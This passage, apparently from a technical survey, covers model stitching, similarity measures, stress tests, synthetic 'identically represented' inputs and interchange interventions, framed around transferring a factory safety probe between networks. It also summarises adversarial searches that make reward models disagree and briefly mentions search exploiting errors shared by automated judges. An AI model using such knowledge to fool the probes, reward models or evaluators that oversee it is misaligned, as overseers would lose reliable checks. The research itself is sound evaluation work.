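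A detector of this kind could warn the engineers, and they could train it without any pictures of fallen workers. However, it tests whether activations look like A's, not whether they are the right ones for the picture. A map that gave the fallen worker the same activations A produces for dropped overalls would pass. The AUROC is also an average over frames. If the mapped activations were unnatural in only 1 frame in 10,000, even perfect detection of that frame would raise the AUROC from 0.5 to only 0.50005, so the engineers should also look at the energy of individual rare frames.

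A high AUROC can also overstate a problem, since the detector may respond to a difference that doesn't affect A's later layers or the probe. The engineers can test the fitting procedure more directly by using it to fit a map from A to itself before they use it for B. The correct map changes nothing, so the old probe should classify every frame the same way with the map as without it. If it doesn't, the procedure is at fault, because the two networks are identical.

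Work on language models suggests that naturalness is hard to define with simple statistics. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations lie in regions towards which the model's layers pull nearby points, which distinguishes them from synthetic activations with a similar distribution. A map could therefore match the receiver's means and variances and still produce unnatural activations. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) takes a more flexible approach and trains a diffusion model, the kind used to generate images, to learn the whole distribution of activations. Both papers mainly study activations that researchers alter on purpose, but the same tools might work on the output of a stitching layer.

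### Direct matching as a remedy

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching instead of task loss matching for measuring similarity. They supported this with two further tests from *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). In the first, they compressed a layer's activations by different amounts and checked whether the similarity score fell along with the accuracy of a linear probe. In the second, they compared layers across twin networks in the same way. Direct matching, scored by the joined network's accuracy, had rank correlations with probe accuracy of 0.86 to 0.92 in the first test and 0.89 to 0.98 in the second.

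The distance at the join was less dependable. For ResNets trained on ImageNet, it did not correlate significantly with probe accuracy in the second test. In both tests, the probes predicted the ordinary classes, so the good results aren't evidence that direct matching would detect the loss of a rare distinction.

Direct matching may not preserve goal-relevant distinctions, because it adds up the error in every direction, including those the receiver doesn't use. In the earlier example, the coordinate for a person on the floor had a variance of 0.0001. A map that erases this coordinate has a smaller error than one that keeps it but adds an error of 0.001 in a coordinate that no later layer uses. Direct matching would choose the first map, although only the second keeps the alarm working.

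Csiszárik and colleagues compared two ways of fitting stitching maps limited to a rank of 4, 8 or 16. At each rank, training on the receiver's outputs gave better accuracy than least squares, which keeps the directions that explain the most variance. They concluded that the variance along a direction is a poor guide to how much information it holds.

Athanasiadis and colleagues call the output-based errors too forgiving and direct matching too penalizing. As a compromise, they match the receiver's activations at every layer from the join through the last one before the output. Errors that the later layers amplify then count several times, while errors they suppress count mainly at the join. This usually gave higher similarity than direct matching. Both this method and direct matching can still join networks that use different cues.

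The engineers have an advantage over researchers who compare whole networks, because they know which direction the old probe reads. They could add a term to direct matching that penalises errors in the probe's score,

$$\big(w \cdot T(b) - w \cdot a\big)^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two networks' activations on the same frame. The extra term would stop the map from trading the probe's direction for one that nobody uses. It is still an average over the fitting data, so it needs enough frames with people on the floor.

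### Stitching large vision models

The experiments so far used small networks. Mai and colleagues stitched four large 24-layer vision models: CLIP and SigLIP2, trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3, trained on images alone. They found that these models can be stitched reliably by first fitting the map to the receiver's final activations and then training it on the labels.

The table gives accuracy on three image collections for joins at layer 22. The first two rows are the controls, in which a model has the same extra module but is not joined to another model.

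| Sender and receiver | Satellite images | Moths and butterflies | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 into itself | 69.9% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| SigLIP2 into itself | 68.9% | 87.3% | 89.3% |
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2 | 71.8% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2 | 72.2% | 91.9% | 91.0% |

CLIP was the exception when it served as sender. Joined to SigLIP2 at layer 22, it scored 62.9% on the satellite images, below SigLIP2's own control, while the reverse pair scored 71.9%. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak sender may discard information that the receiver can't recover.

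Mai and colleagues also fitted maps to the receiver's final activations on 1.1 million general images, without labels. On the satellite images, these maps gave 53.8% and 50.0% in the two directions, compared with 54.7% and 50.8% for maps fitted on satellite images. They conclude that stitching captures a "fundamental alignment" between two models and not just a solution to one task. This is stronger evidence of shared content than a good fit to labels, because labels could not have determined where the map sends each cluster. But they then trained a new linear classifier on the joined network's output. A new classifier can learn to separate the classes wherever the map puts them, so the result doesn't show that an old probe would still work.

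Their goal also differed from the engineers'. They wanted joined networks that were more accurate, or that needed less compute than running several models side by side. They suggest that some mismatch at the join may help, because a perfect imitation of the receiver could do no better than the receiver, but the same mismatch is an error for someone moving a monitor.

Mai and colleagues argue that fitting the final activations first reduces the risk of off-distribution activations. This may be true, but they report no test with a detector after the second stage of training. Balogh and Jelasity's maps also started from a faithful solution, but training on labels still made them unnatural.

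Higher average accuracy can hide new errors on individual images. On 1,612 satellite images, SigLIP2 joined to DINOv2 was more accurate overall than either control, but while it correctly classified 47 images that both controls got wrong, it misclassified 40 that both got right. The researchers had balanced a very uneven collection to get a test set with 26 images from each of 62 classes, so the results don't show how well the joined model would perform on rare classes.

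## Off-distribution and adversarial tests of a learned map

Engineers usually test a fitted map on held-out data, such as unused footage from the same cameras. A good result shows that the map has not just memorised its fitting data. But two maps that give the same answers on nearly everything these cameras record have nearly the same expected loss, and a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of that loss. To find out which map preserves the distinction between the fallen worker and the dropped overalls, the engineers need frames on which the two maps differ.

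### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. In one of their examples, a simple model of an epidemic, infections initially grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days people stay infectious. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when $\beta = 1.2$ and $D = 1$ and when $\beta = 0.25$ and $D = 20$, but the first epidemic peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 48%.

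To look for the same effect in neural networks, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. On ordinary ImageNet test images, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

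Ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease also differed more from one another on images from a camera type absent from their training data than on the standard test set. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 language models to rate how similar two sentences are. All the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90, but the models differed widely in how much they associated occupations with gender. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

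When a procedure is underspecified, some of the models with equally good held-out scores may behave as intended, but their scores can't be used to identify which ones. A conflict between the training data and the intended task is a different problem. For example, a skin cancer classifier may rely on ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Because the marks predict the label, the classifier with the best held-out score has to use them, and retraining it with another seed won't help.

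Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found the same problem in a component much like a stitching layer: a trained module that connects a frozen speech encoder to a language model in a speech recogniser. They trained the module and a small set of adjustments to the language model six times from identical starting weights. On held-out recordings from the same source as the training data, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the lowest error rate on the first set had the highest on the second.

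A larger and more varied training set reduced the differences on most measures but did not remove them. The module has 35.7 million trainable parameters, far more than most affine maps have, so a stitching layer might vary less.

Networks may differ more on rare inputs than on common ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that language models trained with different seeds converge less reliably on infrequent tokens than on frequent ones (*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*).

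The factory engineers can use these findings in a simple test: fit the map several times, then run the old probe on each version's output for unusual footage. Least squares with a fixed penalty gives the same map whatever the seed, so engineers who use it need to vary the sample of frames and the penalty too. If the versions disagree about a frame, the fitting data don't settle the answer. Even if they agree, they may all ignore a direction that never varied in the fitting data.

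D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a specific requirement on inputs chosen for that purpose. They describe three types:

- A stratified test scores subgroups separately, like the audits of rare cases described earlier.
- A shifted test uses data from a different source. The engineers could use a camera that supplied no fitting footage.
- A contrastive test changes one thing in an input and checks the effect on the output. The engineers could film a worker lying beside the conveyor belt, then film overalls in the same place.

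### Identically represented inputs

Hand-picked stress tests only cover differences that somebody has thought of. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, generate test inputs from one of the networks instead. They use identically represented inputs, which are different inputs to which a network gives almost the same activations at a chosen layer. For a sender $f$ and a real image $x$, another image $x'$ qualifies if

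$$\frac{\lVert f_{\le i}(x') - f_{\le i}(x)\rVert}{\lVert f_{\le i}(x)\rVert} \le \rho$$

for some small tolerance $\rho$. To build such an image, the researchers follow these steps:

1. They fill $x'$ with random noise.
2. They run $x$ and $x'$ through the sender and measure the distance between their activations at layer $i$.
3. They adjust the pixels of $x'$ slightly to reduce that distance, leaving the sender's weights unchanged.
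4. They repeat the second and third steps until the distance is small.

The finished image may still look like noise to a person, because it only has to reproduce whatever affects the sender's activations at that layer.

Nanda and colleagues then gave both images to a second network and measured how similar its activations were for $x$ and $x'$. For two ResNet-18 classifiers trained from different random initial weights, the centered kernel alignment between their activations on ordinary images was 0.967. But when $x'$ was built from one classifier and tested on the other, the similarity between the second classifier's activations for $x$ and $x'$ was 0.61, and it was 0.56 when the classifiers swapped roles. So the two classifiers represented ordinary images similarly, but each responded to some changes that the other ignored.

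A harsher version of the test searches for an $x'$ that matches $x$ in the first network but differs from it as much as possible in the second. Similarity then fell below 0.1 for every pair in this comparison, including those that scored about 0.94 on the milder version. Because every pair fails, the harsher version can't help an engineer choose between these pairs.

### Fitting the map on these inputs

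Athanasiadis and colleagues combined this idea with stitching. They replace each fitting image $x$ with an identically represented $x'$, fit the map on the replacements, and test the joined network on ordinary images. With soft label matching, the fitting problem becomes

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(h(x'),\, g(x'))\big].$$

The sender gives $x$ and $x'$ almost the same activations, so the joined network gives them almost the same output: $h(x') \approx h(x)$. The problem is therefore nearly the same as

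$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(h(x),\, g(x'))\big].$$

The map learns to produce, for each real image, the output that the receiver alone produces for that image's synthetic partner. If the receiver is insensitive to the same differences as the sender, then $g(x') \approx g(x)$, and the map works on real images. If the receiver responds to a difference that the sender ignores, the map learns the wrong output, and the joined network's output differs from the receiver's on real images.

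Suppose again that A relies on outline and B on the colour of clothing. A synthetic image that matches B's activations for a worker may contain the right colour but no human outline, so A, run on its own, detects no person in it. A map fitted on such images turns B's activations for a worker into A's activations for a scene without one. The joined network then misses workers even in ordinary footage, and the engineers can infer from this that A and B use different cues. They would use this map only as a test and fit another for use in the factory.

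The test detects distinctions that A makes and B does not, but not the reverse. The engineers need the first direction because they defined the probe on A.

Task loss matching is a useful control. It uses the correct label of $x$ as the target for both images, so replacing $x$ with $x'$ should change little. If the joined network did much worse after the replacement, the synthetic images would probably match the originals poorly.

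Athanasiadis and colleagues joined four senders to the same receiver, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

- the receiver itself;
- a network trained in the same way from different random weights;
- a network that learned its features without labels, and only its final classifier with them;
- a network trained on photographs with added pixels whose colour revealed the class.

The last network did barely better than guessing on photographs without the added pixels, so it relied almost entirely on this shortcut. When the researchers used it as the sender, they fitted and tested the map on photographs with the pixels, so both networks had their usual cues.

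They scored each joined network by how closely its class probabilities matched the receiver's. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers for all four senders, whichever error they minimised. On identically represented inputs, agreement fell more steeply the more the sender differed from the receiver, and for the shortcut network it quickly fell to chance. Task loss matching was the exception and behaved much as before. That is the expected result for the control and suggests that the synthetic images were good matches.

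For the other errors, the choice of fitting images therefore mattered more than the choice of error.

The pattern broadly held for other architectures and for larger images, but two identical networks sometimes failed the test. When Athanasiadis and colleagues used soft label matching to join ViT-Base, a vision transformer, to itself, the fitting did not produce the identity map, which changes nothing. Before drawing conclusions from a poor result for B and A, the engineers should check that A passes the same test when joined to itself.

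### Cues that neither network has learned

A map can also exploit a cue that neither network learned to use, as Smith and colleagues' experiments with noise suggested. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this by connecting a sender trained on ten ImageNet classes to the CIFAR-10 receiver. They fitted the map on CIFAR-10 photographs with added pixel patterns that revealed the class. Neither network had seen these patterns in training, so only the map could have learned to use them.

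After fitting, the joined network's agreement with the receiver was compared on two sets of test photographs. One set had the same patterns as before, and the other had patterns swapped between classes. Lower agreement on the swapped set meant that the joined network relied on the patterns.

With ordinary stitching, the stitched network relied on the patterns under every error tested, most of all when each class always had its pattern in the same place. With identically represented inputs, the drop in performance was much smaller and often close to zero, although transformers fitted by soft label matching still relied on the patterns somewhat. Task loss matching continued to exploit the patterns even on these inputs, because its targets don't depend on how the receiver responds to the synthetic images.

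The engineers could easily create such a cue by accident. Suppose they stage falls for the fitting data and put a blue mat on the floor to protect the actors. The map might learn to turn the mat into activations that trigger the alarm. Held-out staged frames would not reveal this, because they show the mat too. The engineers should also film falls on bare concrete and overalls on the mat.

### Robust and ordinary networks

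An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give the wrong answer. Adversarial training adds such examples to a network's training data to make it more robust. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, joined robust and ordinary classifiers in both directions. When they fitted the map for accuracy on ordinary images, the joined network was about as accurate as the originals, wherever they placed the join.

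Robustness carried over less well. With an ordinary sender, it disappeared when the join came after the first few layers. Even when the researchers joined a robust network to itself, the fitted map often reduced robustness while raising ordinary accuracy.

Balogh and Jelasity then fitted maps on adversarial examples. Two robust networks joined by such a map kept both kinds of accuracy. A robust network joined to an ordinary one generally did not. The exceptions were mainly cases where the robust network was the sender and the join was near the output. They concluded that robust and ordinary networks are similar with respect to accuracy but not, in general, robustness, and that it makes no sense to call two networks similar without naming the property being compared.

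Athanasiadis and colleagues revised the first half of that conclusion. On ordinary images, their standard stitches also made robust and ordinary networks look alike. When they fitted the maps on identically represented inputs, the networks agreed much less, and pairs of robust networks agreed most. The earlier accuracy figures remain valid, but they are not evidence that the two kinds of network process ordinary images similarly.

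Part of the advantage of robust pairs may come from the synthetic images. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, built similar images but started from a photograph of another class instead of noise. The images made with ordinary networks looked almost identical to the starting photograph, while those made with robust networks contained recognisable parts of the target, such as a fish's fins. A receiver may respond more sensibly to a picture with visible fins than to something resembling noise, regardless of which cues the two networks use on real photographs.

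Klabunde and colleagues also found that as networks became more robust, their predictions agreed more on synthetic images but less on ordinary ones. They traced the disagreement on ordinary images to the final classification layer, and retraining it made the predictions more alike. A and B could therefore ignore the same changes to an image and still need a new probe, so the engineers should test the old probe on real frames as well.

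### Pulling correlated cues apart

If the engineers already suspect a particular cue, they can test it directly. For outline and high-visibility clothing, they can film all four combinations on the factory floor:

| What lies on the floor | Correct output | Map that preserves outline | Map that preserves colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in high-visibility clothing | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Worker in dark clothing | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
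| High-visibility overalls | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Nothing | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

The two maps differ only in the middle rows, so a test set with only the first and last rows can't distinguish between them. As in the earlier audit, the engineers should also run A's old probe on the same frames.

Each added yes-or-no cue doubles the number of combinations to test, so five cues, such as clothing, mat, lighting, camera and location, require 32. A standard experimental design can cover every pair of values for up to seven such cues in eight combinations, but it could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as dark clothing at night on the mat.

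Correlations between cues can also weaken naturally in data from a new source. D'Amour and colleagues predicted eye pressure from genetic variants, many of which nearly always occur together. They built 1,000 predictors by choosing different variants from each correlated group. All did about equally well on new British patients, but their accuracy varied much more on non-British patients. The rank correlation between the predictors' accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135. If the company has a second factory with different uniforms, cues that the engineers never thought to test separately might no longer appear together in its footage.

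### Searching for disagreement

The engineers can also search for failures automatically. When two models give different answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes finding or synthesising images on which two models disagree, then asking people which is right. This can be much more efficient than random testing. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six networks as predictors of how different two faces look to people. Pairs of faces chosen to make the networks disagree identified a single best network, while random and systematically chosen pairs did not.

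A search that can change any pixel may produce images that people don't recognise. To avoid this, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched only among pictures from an image generator. They compared four robust classifiers two at a time, looking for pictures that the two put in different classes with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 of these pictures.

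On pictures built to make two classifiers disagree, each of the four classifiers tested matched people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them 85.0–86.8% of the time. Each choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers, so the average over all four had to be close to 50%. The classifiers' scores therefore show that none of the four was much better than the others, but they aren't evidence that any of them was guessing.

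A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in the search. On average, they matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between participants on the same pictures. The search therefore found weaknesses that many classifiers share.

Text models need a different kind of search, because text can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. Reward models score a language model's answers to predict what people would prefer. People and other language models judged that the method succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. Some of the highly scored answers had no punctuation or had random text in the middle.

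Training can also make disagreement easier to find on new prompts. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), a group of preference models strongly disagreed on 10.0% of comparisons before such training and 33.7% after it.

For the fallen worker, the engineers could use a simulator of the factory floor. Let $\theta$ describe a scene by the person's posture and clothing, the lighting, the camera angle and any objects in the way. Every scene contains a person on the floor, and $x_\theta$ is the resulting picture. The search looks for the scene with the lowest score from the transferred probe:

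$$\min_\theta \; w \cdot T\big(b(x_\theta)\big) + c.$$

A negative score means the probe misses the person. A second search covers scenes with no one on the floor and maximizes the score to find false alarms. Reznik and colleagues used a search method that needs only the models' outputs, so the simulator would not have to supply gradients. The engineers can then stage the worst scenes with an actor to check whether the real cameras give the same result.

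The simulator provides an independent check because it records where the person is. A's old probe would be a weaker check because the transferred probe may share its errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about groups of automated judges: a search can exploit an error that all of them share without making them disagree.

### Limits of these tests

Nobody has a true measure of how similar two networks are, so Athanasiadis and colleagues could only check that their scores fell in a sensible order. The engineers can partly avoid this problem because they care about the alarm, and whether someone is on the floor in a given frame has a correct answer. They can also create known differences. For example, they could train a copy of B with labels that treat people and overalls alike, confirm with a new probe that the copy has lost the distinction, and check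 that it scores worse than B on the test.

The experiments that fit maps using identically represented inputs also cover only image classifiers, though stitching has been applied to other networks. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) stitched together parts of world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. They tested whether a planner could still reach its goals with the stitched models, and several pairs lost little performance. Planning success is closer to real use than prediction error, but it does not show whether the models ignore the same changes to their inputs. For language models, a trained search like that of Bukharin and colleagues might find different texts with nearly the same activations.

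A failure on a synthetic image that looks like noise may never matter in a factory. Generators and simulators reduce this problem, but the engineers can also search their own archive for pairs of real frames that produce nearly the same activations in B, even though A's probe raises the alarm for only one of them. Such a pair is a natural version of an identically represented input. The archive doesn't contain situations that the cameras never recorded, so this search complements the simulator.

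A search can prove that a map fails but not that it is safe. Bukharin and colleagues added the answers they had found to the reward models' training data and searched again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. The models may have become reliable, or only resistant to this attack. Failures can also be specific to one model. In a theoretical analysis, D'Amour and colleagues constructed a small shift in the data that tripled one model's error but hardly affected another model with the same ordinary test score. The engineers therefore need to search again whenever they refit the map.

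To learn how much confidence to place in a search that finds no failures, the engineers can deliberately damage a working map, for instance so that it ignores workers in dark clothing, and see whether the search finds the fault. They should repeat this with several faults and more than one search method, using the same amount of computation as in the real test. Even then, the results won't give the failure rate in the factory, because the search selects difficult scenes. To estimate that rate, they need a separate sample of falls that reflects how people fall there.

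## Interchange interventions: testing whether a mapped concept keeps its causal role

The tests described so far change the input and observe the output, but researchers can also change the activations directly. If they overwrite the part of B's activations that seems to represent posture, everything in B that depends on posture should change to match, and nothing else should. This shows whether the network uses the information, which a good fit or an accurate probe can't establish.

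### Readable and used

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) shows in controlled tests that researchers can extract a property from a network with high accuracy even when the network's task doesn't require it.

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks to count. In one network, the activity of two neurons closely followed the count. But when the researchers copied the values of both neurons from one sequence to another, the network behaved as if the count had changed in only 39.9% of trials. Its errors had no consistent pattern, such as being off by one.

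The probe that decodes most accurately can be the least useful for changing behaviour. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted probes for the birth year of 8,000 named people in the language model Llama-2-7B. They then copied the value along each probe's direction from one person to another and compared the model's predicted decade of birth with the second person's real decade. The probe fitted without a penalty had the lowest decoding error, but copying along its direction gave a mean squared error of 13.7, the same as without copying. Copying along the direction of a ridge probe, which decoded less accurately, reduced this error to 7.1.

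The ridge penalty helped because chance correlations had given large weights to directions with little variance. But in the earlier factory example, the same penalty erased the coordinate for a person on the floor, so an engineer can't use variance alone to separate noise from the low-variance directions that matter.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features behind a probe for truthfulness with those that most affected a language model's "true" or "false" answers. Only 12 features were in the top 100 for both. Removing 16 shared features changed the answer on 13% of statements, compared with about 6% for 16 features that mattered mainly to the probe, and 1% for random features.

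Whether a mapped concept needs to keep its causal role in B depends on the specification. An alarm only has to read posture correctly, even if B does not use posture itself. A goal or rule meant to influence B's behaviour needs a representation that B's later layers use. An alarm may also benefit from such a representation, because B's training does not directly favour keeping unused information reliable.

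### Comparing a network with an algorithm

To specify a concept's role, researchers first write down a simple algorithm that contains the concept. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a circuit with four binary inputs. One gate checks whether the first two inputs are equal, another checks the last two, and a third checks whether those two gates agree. One can intervene on this circuit by fixing a gate's output at 1, whatever its inputs, and working out the new result.

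A network implements the circuit if interventions on its activations have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the gates. This relation is called causal abstraction. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm, $i$ an intervention on the network and $\tau$ a translation from the network's values to the algorithm's. The requirement is

$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_i(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

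Intervening on the network and then translating the result must agree with translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

The usual test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, replace part of the base activations with the corresponding part of the source activations, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The algorithm gives the counterfactual answer, which is the output the network should produce if the replaced part holds the chosen variable. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that produce this answer.

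Many swaps should leave the output unchanged, so *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) concentrates on pairs for which the swap should change it. In the factory, the probability that two random frames differ in whether a person is on the floor is $2p(1-p)$, or about 0.0002 when $p = 1/10{,}000$. A swap that had no effect would score an IIA of 99.98% on random pairs, so the engineers need to deliberately pair frames that show a fallen worker with frames that don't.

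### Rotating the activations before the swap

Early tests swapped whole neurons, but a network may spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons hold a rotated version of the inputs:

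$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ.$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The base input $(0,1)$ gives activations of $-0.34$ and $0.94$, and the source input $(1,1)$ gives $0.60$ and $1.28$. Suppose we want to change only the first input from 0 to 1. Copying the first neuron's activation from source to base gives a total of $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the network still answers "false", although the correct counterfactual answer is "true".

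The variable is spread across both neurons, so we first undo the 20-degree rotation, which makes the two coordinates equal to the inputs. Replacing the first coordinate turns $(0,1)$ into $(1,1)$, and rotating back gives $0.60$ and $1.28$. The total is now 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation, so distributed alignment search learns it:

1. Researchers choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network and the number of coordinates to reserve for the variable.
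2. They run a base and a source input through the network up to that layer.
3. They multiply both sets of activations by an orthogonal matrix $Q$.
4. They replace the base's reserved coordinates with the source's and keep the others.
5. They rotate the result back with $Q^{-1}$ and run the remaining layers.
6. They compare the output with the algorithm's counterfactual answer and adjust $Q$ to reduce the error, without changing the network.

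If $D$ is a matrix that keeps the reserved coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new activations are

$$h_{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

Researchers then measure IIA, ideally on pairs that they did not use to fit $Q$.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks that judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. This is the circuit above with arbitrary objects instead of binary inputs. With the two equality checks as variables, the best rotation reached an IIA of 1.00 on the pairs used to fit it, while a search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60. With the identity of the first object as the variable, IIA stayed close to chance (0.5). The network's output was equally compatible with both algorithms, so only the interventions could distinguish between them.

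They also found that a successful swap can leave the content of a variable uncertain. In a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, some coordinates appeared to hold the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". A second rotation split these coordinates almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. Apparently, the model stored both words together and later layers computed their relation.

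Rotations also gave above-chance interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in an untrained network once its hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than its input. Other proofs and experiments show that high IIA can be misleading.

### Swapping a count between two networks

The same operation can move a variable from one network to another. Suppose two networks receive a series of objects, then a signal to answer, and must produce one response for each object. Each network has two numbers in its activations, and a known rotation turns them into a count and a phase. The phase is 0 while objects arrive and 1 while the network answers.

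The sender has received five objects and is still waiting for the signal. The receiver has received three objects and is about to answer. Their activations and rotations are:

$$h_s = \begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix},\quad Q_s = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\\ -0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad h_r = \begin{pmatrix}3\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad Q_r = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & -0.6\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each network's rotation recovers its count and phase:

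$$Q_s h_s = \begin{pmatrix}5\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q_r h_r = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

We now copy the sender's count into the receiver and leave the receiver's phase alone, then rotate back with the receiver's own matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}5\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q_r^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}5\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4.6\\-2.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

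If the count has kept its role, the receiver produces five responses and stops. If it still produces three, it gets the count from somewhere else. Four responses would suggest that it uses the coordinate but on a different scale. If it starts waiting for more objects, the swap has also changed the phase.

The reverse swap puts a count of 3 into the network that is still waiting. If the signal comes next, it should give three responses. If another object arrives first, it should give four, because a count that keeps its role must also increase correctly. Ordinary stitching would have moved the whole state, so the receiver would have received both the sender's count and phase.

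One successful pair of counts wouldn't be enough, because Grant and colleagues found that swaps within a single network failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. Success with 3 and 5 is weak evidence that a swap would work with 2 and 19.

### Model Alignment Search

In *Model Alignment Search*, Satchel Grant extends distributed alignment search to several networks. Each network $i$ has one matrix $Q_i$, a rotation with an adjustable overall scale, which puts the shared variable into the same coordinates for every network. To move the variable from network $j$ to network $i$, one computes

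$$h_{\text{new}} = Q_i^{-1}\big[(I-D_i)\,Q_i\,h_i + D_j\,Q_j\,h_j\big],$$

where $D_i$ and $D_j$ select the shared coordinates. If the networks differ in size, the method adds or removes rows so that the vectors match. Ten networks need ten matrices, whereas ordinary stitching in every direction would need 90.

For two networks, the method trains both matrices on four kinds of swap: from the first network to the second, from the second to the first, and within each network. The networks stay frozen. The swaps within a network help keep information that the network doesn't use out of the shared coordinates, because those coordinates must also control that network's behaviour.

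Grant fits the matrices on 10,000 swaps, tests them on held-out swaps and reports the IIA of the worst direction. This prevents a good result in one direction from hiding a failure in the other. But each direction's IIA is an average, like a stitching loss, so a rare failure hardly affects it.

The variable can be something specific, such as the count, or all the information that affects behaviour. In the second case, the counterfactual answer is whatever the sender would have done next. If the matrices exchange every coordinate, the procedure becomes ordinary stitching with the map $Q_i^{-1}Q_j$.

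### Why stitching needed fewer dimensions

Grant compared the methods on pairs of gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single list of numbers forward. The causal methods could transfer the networks' behaviour with as few as four coordinates. Ordinary stitching worked almost perfectly with a rank-2 map, whose outputs all lie in a plane.

Stitching can manage with fewer dimensions because it replaces the receiver's whole state. Let $W$ be the stitching map, and let $z_s$ and $z_r$ be the rotated activations of sender and receiver. Then

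$$z_r = Q_r W Q_s^{-1} z_s = X z_s, \qquad z_r^{(1)} = \sum_k X_{1k}\, z_s^{(k)}.$$

The sum covers all the sender's coordinates, so the stitch can draw on those that, as noted earlier, don't affect the sender's own behaviour.

The stitch also needs only one adequate receiver state for each behaviour. A GRU with four responses left to give may be in any of many slightly different states, depending on which objects came before. The map can send all the corresponding sender states to a single receiver state. The remaining behaviour depends only on the count and the phase, so a plane may contain one suitable state for each combination.

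A causal swap leaves the rest of the receiver's state in place, and the rest varies from trial to trial. If it still contains part of the old count, the receiver has two conflicting counts. The swapped coordinates must therefore include everything the receiver uses for the variable and work with whatever the rest of the state contains.

Grant's method makes it harder for irrelevant sender information to help, but some may still get through. Keeping the number of shared coordinates small reduces this risk.

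In the factory example, successfully swapping the posture variable in both directions would support the claim that A and B both use posture. A good stitch can't support that claim.

### Results on counting tasks

Behaviour transferred well between GRUs trained on the same counting task from different random weights, both through their hidden states and through the vectors that represent single input tokens. But *representational similarity analysis*, which compares the pattern of distances between activations in two networks, gave low scores for the token vectors. This was partly because it used rank correlations. With ordinary correlations, the scores were close to their maximum.

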